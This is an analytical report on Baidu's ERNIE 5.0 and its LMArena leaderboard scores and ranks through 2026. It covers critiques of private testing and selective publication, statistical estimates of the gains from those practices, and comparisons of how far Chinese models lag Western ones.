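The changelog lists two more builds, Preview-1120 and Preview-1220, only for the leaderboard on questions about images. If the digits are dates, Baidu had at least six builds ready for testing between late October and 10 January.

The reported scores rose each time, from 1,432 to 1,460. A company that keeps entering new versions will eventually get a lucky score, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the model improved. Later votes are better evidence. By October 2026, the scores of the first preview and the January build had both fallen, but they were still 28 points apart, so voters did prefer the January build. By March, though, Preview-1203 was only two points behind the January build, so most of the improvement came before that last entry.

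#### Did the first preview fall to 24th?

Decrypt reported that ERNIE 5.0 fell to 24th place in November 2025. AIgazine had earlier reported Preview-1022 tied for second. The two ranks probably don't measure the same thing, so the difference may not reflect a sharp decline.

The preview's second place meant only that no more than one model was clearly better, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led with 1,452.

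Nine models joined the text leaderboard between the preview's arrival and the end of November, including Gemini 3 Pro and two versions each of Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even if all nine ranked above the preview, that would account for only nine of the 22 places it lost. The rest must have come from a switch to raw ranks, or from extra votes that lowered its score or narrowed its interval. With the top models less than about 20 points apart, 24th is a believable raw rank for a score near 1,430 and isn't evidence that the model got worse.

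#### Did Preview-1203 lead the world?

Pandaily reported on 24 December that Preview-1203 was the first Chinese model to top the leaderboard. This is wrong, since Gemini 3 Pro was far ahead. All seven entries that ranked above ERNIE in January were listed by 17 December, so Preview-1203 was probably eighth at best.

Pandaily cites only AIbase. It says ERNIE beat Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, none of which was leading at the time. As one site copied another, a report that ERNIE ranked first among Chinese models may have become a claim that it ranked first worldwide.

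### The argument of *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of how companies enter models, predates ERNIE 5.0. It analyzes about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

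Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. A company can submit several versions of an unreleased model under code names. Users vote on them, and LMArena tells the company the scores. The company then releases one version, and the public never sees the others' scores. In the first three months of 2025, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

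Like a new model that starts surprisingly high, the version with the best score has probably been lucky, so its score tends to be too high. The Bradley–Terry calculation can't correct for this, because it treats the published version's votes as an ordinary sample and takes no account of the versions the company dropped.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered the same version of a small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

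#### Unequal access to data

A company that runs its own model for LMArena receives every prompt that users send to that model, so entering more versions and appearing in more battles give it more examples of what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, took part in more than 3.3% on any day.

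These prompts are useful because many are submitted again. Of those Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of training data to see how much such data could help. They tested each version on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, and had another AI model judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

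| Share of training examples from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but the model did slightly worse on general knowledge. It had learned to answer this kind of prompt in a way the judge preferred without becoming more knowledgeable.

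Unequal access to LMArena's data probably lowered ERNIE's placing, if it had any effect. Singh and colleagues attribute 62.8% of the data to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. These companies had probably seen far more of LMArena's prompts than Baidu had, although the estimates stop nine months before the January ranking.

### Was LMArena's reply convincing?

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of these findings. It is right about the size of the effect, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to selective publication.

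LMArena estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with about 100 points for ten versions in their summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text.

The gain depends on how much the simulated versions' scores vary. Gaining 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 65 points, and gaining 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27. After 3,000 votes, luck alone produces a standard deviation of only about six points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11.

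Larger gains are possible only if the versions really differ. The company has then found a version that voters like better, and its higher score should last. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing, but that depends on whether voters' preferences are a good guide to quality.

LMArena correctly pointed out that the 17-point gap between the two identical models could easily be due to chance, since their scores had overlapping intervals of about ±21 points. But this does not justify selective publication, because a company that publishes only its highest score is choosing the version that benefited most from chance.

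LMArena denied having a secret policy and said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models, but they did not make clear how many versions a large company might be testing at once.

LMArena objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard with an AI judge, not by human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help, but not how many Arena points it would add. LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9%, against 8.8% in the paper. Most of that difference arises because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%.

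LMArena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it doesn't address the concern that a company could test dozens of versions and release the one that scores best. He added that the hidden scores would have helped the public judge how well each company was doing.

### What the rules allowed in January 2026

LMArena (2025) responded on 27 May with rules that still let every company test several versions privately before release. If a company had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

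The "preliminary" tag LMArena introduced in September is broader, because it applies no matter how few versions a company tested. It shows readers that a private test took place, but not how many other versions the company tried or how they scored. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of about three versions at a time and for every score to be published. Arena's April 2026 rules included neither, so when ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined, companies could almost certainly still test several versions and publish one.

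Baidu used private testing at least once. Preview-1022 had the preliminary tag in November, which meant that users had voted on it anonymously before its release. AIgazine misread the tag as a sign that Baidu was still refining the model. Private testing was normal practice. Arena's FAQ says that every model provider tests a "differing variety of variants", and Zhang describes AI labs using the site to choose from dozens of internal candidates.

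Most of the January build's first votes probably came from anonymous testing too. Its apparent build date leaves only about five days for the test, which means it received nearly 1,000 votes a day. LMArena could collect votes that quickly. Under the May 2025 rules, it gave a new model five times the normal weight when choosing battles, until the model had 3,000 votes. We can't tell from the short test whether Baidu was trying other builds at the same time.

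### How much could picking the best version add?

Suppose that Baidu had four equally good versions with a true score of 1,455, and that each had enough votes for an interval of ±9. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, so the standard deviation of each score is 9 / 1.96, or about 4.6 points. On average, the highest of four independent draws from a bell curve is 1.03 standard deviations above the middle:

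Expected gain = 1.03 × 4.6 ≈ 4.7 points

The highest-scoring of the four versions would score about 1,460 on average, even though all four have a true score of 1,455. There is a 94% chance that at least one would score above that true score. Testing more versions increases the gain, but slowly.

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from publishing the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
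| 2 | 3 points |
| 4 | 5 points |
| 10 | 7 points |
| 27 | 9 points |
| 50 | 10 points |

This calculation assumes that luck for one version is unrelated to luck for the others. Yang and Chen (2026) checked this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* using 135,632 public votes from LMArena, and found that the random errors in scores for models from the same company were almost unrelated. Each version on LMArena has its own battles, so each has a separate chance to be lucky. On fixed tests, similar models answer the same questions and often make the same mistakes, so a company gains less by trying many versions.

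Losing five points would have mattered a little in January. Judging by the March scores of the models just below it, ERNIE would have been level with GPT-5.1 (High) at 1,455 and just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Losing nine points, the gain from 27 versions, could have put it outside the top ten.

#### Why this applies only in part to ERNIE

ERNIE 5.0's four entries differed in quality. The 28-point gap between the first and last persisted for months, so Baidu was mostly entering better models rather than resubmitting equally good ones until one scored well by chance. Preview-1203 and the January build are closer to the example, because later votes gave them almost the same score. Picking the higher-scoring of two equally good versions adds only about three points.

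All four entries were also public. LMArena kept the previews on the leaderboard under their own names, so anyone could see that the January build was the latest of several. It was journalists who picked out the highest score. Hidden tests would be a greater concern, but nobody outside Baidu and LMArena knows whether Baidu tested other builds there besides those listed.

Yang and Chen suggest asking how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its lead became doubtful. ERNIE's January lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 12 points, or roughly 2.5 times the standard error (the likely size of the random error in that gap). If the two models were equal, a single version of ERNIE would have had a 0.7% chance of such a lead. With seven equal versions, the chance that at least one would lead by that much rises to about 4.5%, and with eight it passes the usual 5% limit. The lead is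 therefore doubtful if Baidu tested more than seven such versions.

Any luck of this kind also fades as votes accumulate. The first 4,813 votes were about a quarter of ERNIE's total by late March, so a five-point bonus from January would have shrunk to little more than one point. ERNIE's later fall to 1,452 fits this pattern, but ordinary luck and changing conditions would explain it just as well. Preview-1203's score hardly moved between December and March, which is weak evidence against routine cherry-picking by Baidu.

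The effect on ERNIE's rank also depends on what its rivals did. If Google chose its entry from ten versions and Baidu from four, private testing would have helped Google slightly more. ERNIE could then have placed higher than eighth if neither company had tested privately.

### Could someone have manipulated the votes?

Deliberate cheating could have a larger effect than choosing a lucky version. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that dishonest votes, prompts chosen to suit a model, and extra entries that hurt its rivals could each raise that model by as many as 15 to 20 places.

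Changing a few votes can alter a model's placing. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used an older set of 57,477 LMArena votes. Removing five carefully chosen votes changed which model came first, whereas random changes barely affected the overall order. Changing about 35 of ERNIE 5.0's 4,813 votes from losses to wins would have added five points to its score.

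LMArena filters out abnormal voting patterns, checks for bots and limits how many votes one IP address can cast in a day. These studies show that a determined cheat might still succeed, but they contain no evidence that anyone cheated for ERNIE.

The previews could have helped the January build slightly without any cheating. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that voters choose between versions of the same model more decisively than the scores predict, by a factor of 1.37. The January build was initially about nine points ahead of Preview-1203, so in direct contests it might have performed as if it were 12 points ahead. But the previews were only three of its hundreds of possible opponents, and when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

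### Tuning for voters

A company can also train its model to give answers that win votes. Developers routinely show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and use those choices in reinforcement learning. If this makes answers clearer and more useful, the higher Arena score is deserved. The score becomes misleading if the model learns habits that win a quick comparison but don't help in ordinary use. Flattery and forced enthusiasm are examples, and style control does not correct for them.

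The clearest case is Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which came second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could judge them. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version as a separate entry and changed its rules. Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", so it was more at fault for letting people assume they would get the same model than for tuning it.

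#### Did Baidu do the same?

There is no evidence that it did. Baidu's team does seem to have put much effort into creative writing, which probably won votes. The 835 specialists who advised on ERNIE included experts in literature, and creativity was one of the qualities they worked on. In December, Pandaily, a Chinese technology news site, also named creative writing and handling complex instructions as the preview's strengths.

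Hiring writers and scholars to improve a model's stories and speeches can raise its Arena score more than its score on a fixed-answer test. A request for a story or a speech has no correct answer, so voters pick the version they enjoy more. But people who use ERNIE outside LMArena also want better stories and speeches, so this hiring is ordinary product development unless Baidu gave LMArena's voters a version that its customers couldn't use.

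The May 2025 rules let a company tune its model without training by recommending a system prompt for it on the site, such as one asking for warmer or more detailed answers. Arena's April 2026 rules still allowed companies to choose a system prompt, but an undated later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions this option. Baidu has not said whether ERNIE-5.0-0110 had a special system prompt in January.

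ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined the leaderboard eight days before Baidu made ERNIE 5.0 generally available on 22 January. The public could already use a preview, but it isn't clear which build Baidu was serving at the time, or whether the released build was exactly the one that voters had judged. Arena's April 2026 rules require a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to make that model public within two weeks.

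Outsiders would find it harder to detect a difference between the Arena and public versions of ERNIE 5.0 than they did with Llama 4, because Baidu kept the model's weights private. Meta published Llama 4's weights, so anyone could run the official version and compare its answers with those in LMArena battles. A fair comparison for ERNIE would involve sending the same prompts to ERNIE-5.0-0110 on Arena and to the matching build on Baidu's own service, then looking for consistent differences in length, tone and accuracy.

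## How far behind the leading Western models was it, then and later?

ERNIE-5.0-0110 was about seven months behind the leading Western models when it joined LMArena's text leaderboard in January 2026, though the gap ranges from two to ten months depending on the comparison model. It never matched Gemini 3 Pro, which led the leaderboard in January. By autumn its rank had fallen from eighth to the eighties, mainly because newer models kept arriving. In October the new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 82 points ahead of it.

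### How many months behind?

Lag here means the time from when a Western model first reached a given level to when ERNIE 5.0 did. The lags in the table end on 14 January 2026, the day LMArena listed ERNIE-5.0-0110. The release dates come from Epoch AI, except for the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison uses the late-March scores because ERNIE had about four times as many votes by then.

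| Western model | Released | ERNIE 5.0 in comparison | ERNIE's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 (first version), 17 June 2025 (final version) | 4 points ahead, a statistical tie | 10 months or 7 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 1 point behind, a statistical tie | 3.5 months |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 13 November 2025 | 3 points behind, a statistical tie | 2 months |
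| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 34 points behind | Not reached |

Measuring from GPT-5.1's release gives the shortest lag, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same score and came out six weeks earlier. LMArena's voters also rated OpenAI's models of the time lower than their test results would predict, which made those models easier to match on this leaderboard.

Taken literally, the scores give a very unstable estimate of the lag. At ERNIE's January score of 1,460, the earliest Western model above it was Grok 4.1, which had joined the leaderboard 58 days before. At its March score of 1,452, the earliest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a lag of three and a half months. By October ERNIE was at 1,446, one point from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lag was seven months or more. The 14-point drop more than tripled the lag, although all three scores are for the same build.

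The lag jumps like this because the best Western score rises in steps, one major release at a time. One way to avoid the jumps is to assume that the score rose steadily between releases. In March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,448 points and Gemini 3 Pro had 1,486. On a straight line between their release dates, Western models would have reached ERNIE's 1,452 in April 2025 if the line starts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's first version, or in early July if it starts at the final one. That puts ERNIE about nine months or six and a half months behind. With its January score of 1,460, the same method gives about seven months or five.

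The later starting date is probably right. MUFG records the leader of April 2025 as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp", but its April 2026 list has plain "Gemini 2.5 Pro", so voters probably compared ERNIE with the final version from June. A fair estimate of the gap is therefore seven months, give or take a couple of months. Measuring to ERNIE's December preview, which voters liked about as much as the January build, would shorten the gap by three weeks.

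### Do fixed-answer tests give a similar lag?

Scores for other Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index imply lags of roughly six to nine months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.4, between OpenAI's o3 (147.1, from April 2025) and GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025). It came out more than nine months after o3 and less than six months after GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 146.6, slightly below o3, which came out seven and a half months earlier.

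Baidu's own tests put ERNIE 5.0 about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.2 in exams, math, coding and logic. Epoch AI gives those two models 146.2 and 146.6, so we can roughly guess that ERNIE might have scored about 146. OpenAI had passed that level with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, which would put ERNIE nine months behind. This is close to the estimate from Arena scores, and it suggests ERNIE was a fairly typical leading Chinese model of that winter, perhaps a little behind Kimi K2.5.

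All of these lags could be wrong by several months. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.5 is 145.5 to 154.7 and its range for GPT-5 is 147.3 to 156.3, so it isn't certain which is stronger. ERNIE's lag also varied widely by benchmark. It beat even Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, so it had no lag there, but on competition math it still trailed GPT-5 (High) more than five months after that model's release.

### A closing gap, or a match for last year's models?

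After the January result, The Stack called ERNIE 5.0 a "GPT rival" and reported that it now ranked ahead of GPT-5.1, which suggests that the gap was closing. The Decoder put it "on par with OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1 (High)", which implies that Baidu had caught up only with an older model. Baidu's position was closer to The Decoder's, since its technical report conceded a gap to Gemini 3 Pro.

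Baidu's shares rose to a four-year high when the company announced ERNIE 5.0's general availability on 22 January, adding about $1.67 billion to its value, according to The Stack. The rise is evidence of enthusiasm for Baidu, but it is little evidence of the gap between ERNIE and its rivals. The leaderboard result had already been public for a week, and investors may have cared more about a finished product that Baidu could sell to businesses, or about something unrelated to ERNIE.

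The January scores fit both a steady lag and a closing gap. ERNIE was only 29 points behind the leader, but the Google and Anthropic models it had passed were older. Chinese models that stayed seven months behind would keep producing results like this, because each new flagship would match the Western models of seven months earlier. If the gap was closing, later Chinese models should have taken less time to reach each new Western level.

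Later Arena scores support that only weakly. The next Chinese model known to have reached the top ten was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in the week of 13–19 July, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings. Kimi K3's score of 1,489 in early September was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in March, so it took about eight months to match Google's model. The true figure could be as low as six months, because another Chinese model may have matched it sooner, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, which joined Arena in May.

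The gap in points between the best Chinese model and the leader narrowed, then widened again. The September and November figures below come from IT之家, and the October ones from HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026).

| Leaderboard date | Best Chinese model | Leader | Gap | Leader's expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | ERNIE-5.0-0110, 1,460 | Gemini 3 Pro, 1,489 | 29 | 54% |
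| 31 August–6 September | Kimi K3, 1,489 | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | 18 | 53% |
| October | Kimi K3, 1,488 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,528 | 40 | 56% |
| 23–29 November | Kimi K3, 1,488 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | 39 | 56% |

The difference between the 29-point gap in January and the 39-point gap in November could be chance, because each figure has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points. The widening after September is too large to be chance. Google released the Gemini 4 models, and no Chinese company had a model that matched them on the text leaderboard. The gap appeared to be closing in early September, but the same method showed it widening two months later.

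The Epoch index gives slightly more support to the view that the gap is closing. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May 2026, scored 153.2, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4. That is a lag of six months, compared with seven and a half for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are so wide that this six-week improvement could easily be noise.

### From eighth place to the eighties

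ERNIE 5.0 was out of the top ten within weeks. Every model in MUFG's top tens for February, March and April was American.

| Date in 2026 | ERNIE-5.0-0110's rank |
|---|---|
| 15 January | 8th |
| February | reportedly 17th |
| Late March | 25th |
| 8 April | 28th |
| Autumn | in the eighties |

ERNIE's February rank of 17th, reportedly behind new models from ByteDance, Zhipu and Alibaba, is believable. The seven entries above it in January were probably all still there, and four new American ones had joined them: two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.2 Chat. Those eleven would put ERNIE 12th, and the three new Chinese models would move it to 15th. It would be 17th if it also fell behind GPT-5.1 (High) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were both within a few points of it.

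By 8 April, 27 entries were above ERNIE on MUFG's list, seven of which had already been above it in January. ERNIE had lost 20 places, 17 of them to models that joined the list after it. The other three went to GPT-5.1 (High) and the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which it had once led.

ERNIE's falling score helped some of those newcomers overtake it. If it had kept its 1,460 points, it would have ranked just below Grok 4.1, which was 20th on 8 April and had scored 1,461 in late March, and ahead of GPT-5.1 (High), which was 24th. It would therefore still have fallen to somewhere between 21st and 24th, and the lower score moved it down another four to seven places.

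Five of the newcomers were Chinese. Zhipu had GLM-5.1 in 14th place and GLM-5 in 23rd, Alibaba had Qwen3.5-Max-Preview in 15th, ByteDance had Dola Seed 2.0 Pro in 18th, and Moonshot had Kimi K2.5 Thinking in 25th. ERNIE was now sixth among Chinese models, less than three months after it had been first.

ERNIE's fall from 28th to the eighties was also mainly due to new models, since its score fell by only six points between late March and October. Arena logged 54 additions to the text leaderboard between 22 April and 22 October, and the log omits at least one important model, Kimi K3. Some of the 54 probably ranked below ERNIE, because several were very small, such as a 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.2. But many companies entered two or three versions of each release, so a single launch could push ERNIE down several places.

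Kimi K3 shows the effect of newcomers more clearly, because it fell ten places in under three months while its score dropped by only one point. IT之家 listed it 12th with 1,489 points in early September. HelloGitHub listed it 19th with 1,488 points in October, and by late November it was 22nd with the same score.

How fast a model falls in the rankings also depends on its starting score. Claude Opus 4.6 led MUFG's February list and was still seventh in late November, because few new models could beat its score of about 1,503. ERNIE's score of 1,446 was within easy reach of ordinary new releases, and dozens could beat it.

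### ERNIE 5.1 and ERNIE 5.5

Baidu briefly regained first place among Chinese developers with the preview of ERNIE 5.1, which entered the text leaderboard in 13th place on 29 April 2026. According to the announcement copied by traeai, it also ranked seventh in Software & IT Services. Because that category is large, the ranking is less likely to be luck, which makes the overall result more credible.

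ERNIE 5.1's score was probably a little above 1,470. Grok 4.1 Thinking had 1,472 points in late March and ranked 12th on 8 April, and several strong models had joined the leaderboard since then. That would put ERNIE 5.1 about 20 points above ERNIE 5.0, a real improvement in three and a half months. However, Western models had reached that level in mid-November, and Gemini 3 Pro was probably still ahead. By that measure ERNIE 5.1 was more than five months behind, and perhaps further, because early scores tend to be too high.

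Baidu's lead over other Chinese developers lasted less than three months, since Kimi K3 was in the top ten by mid-July. IT之家's weekly tables appear to list Chinese models down to about 30th place. No ERNIE model is in the overall table for early September, so ERNIE 5.1 had probably dropped out of the top 30 by then.

On Baidu's second-quarter earnings call in August, management all but admitted that ERNIE had fallen out of the top tier of AI by saying it would return there. TechNode reported this in *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026), noting that it was a target and not yet an achievement. Baidu's business was doing better than its leaderboard rank. AI accounted for more than half of its revenue for the second quarter in a row, and revenue from renting out AI chips in its cloud rose 283% from a year earlier.

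Baidu's next release, on 11 November, was ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a smaller model rather than the flagship that such a promise calls for. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) gives the model's size as 280 billion parameters, less than an eighth of ERNIE 5.0's total, and says it uses 14 billion of them for each token. It accepts up to a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as ERNIE 5.0's preview did. In Baidu's demonstrations, it wrote scripts that turned architectural references into an editable 3D model, and planned scenes and camera moves for a separate video model to render.

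Baidu also plans to publish the preview's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. A small, cheap model can be very useful without competing for the top of a leaderboard, so we can learn little from the preview about whether Baidu can keep its August promise. That will depend on a full-size ERNIE 5.5 or a later model.

### The leaderboard in late November 2026

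No Chinese model was in the text top ten for 23–29 November, which IT之家 published as follows.

| Rank | Entry | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 ±6 | 18,959 |
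| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 ±4 | 64,030 |

The highest-ranked Chinese model was Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was 26th with 1,484, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 27th with 1,483. These scores are too close for the order to mean much. Kimi K3 was 13 points behind tenth place, so a modest improvement would bring a Chinese model back into the top ten, at least until the next round of American releases.

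By October, ERNIE 5.0 was much further behind. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,528 points and ERNIE had 1,446, a gap of 82 points, up from 29 in January. The leading model's score was 39 points higher than in January, and ERNIE's was 14 points lower. With an 82-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 62% of the votes in which users pick a winner, compared with 54% for Gemini 3 Pro in January.

Users would still choose ERNIE's answer in about 38 of every 100 such contests, partly because many of their questions are easy for both models.

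Gemini 4 Carbon's exact score is somewhat uncertain because it comes from few votes. HelloGitHub's October table shows about 4,400 and IT之家's November table shows 4,255, so the model seems to have gained no new votes between them. Gemini 4 Argon has nearly seven times as many votes, which makes it a safer reference. It was 74 points ahead of ERNIE's October score, which means it would beat ERNIE about 60% of the time.

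#### Web development

Chinese models rank higher on the web development leaderboard than on the text leaderboard, but they are further behind the leader. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was ninth in web development in late November, with 1,752 points against 1,822 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude should win about 60% of the decisive votes between them, compared with 56% for Gemini 4 Carbon against Kimi K3 on the text leaderboard. ERNIE doesn't appear in IT之家's web development list, which runs to 30th place.

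OpenAI had four of the top ten entries in web development but none in the text top ten, a mismatch similar to January's. Google's or Anthropic's best model is therefore a better comparison than OpenAI's for measuring how far a Chinese model trails on the text leaderboard.

#### Price

A buyer could reasonably have accepted a slightly weaker model at ERNIE 5.0's preview price of $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens. By October 2026, Google was charging $0.75 and $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (High), which was tenth on HelloGitHub's list with 1,496 points. For nearly the same price, customers could get a model that scored 50 points higher than ERNIE 5.0 and that voters should prefer to it about 57% of the time.
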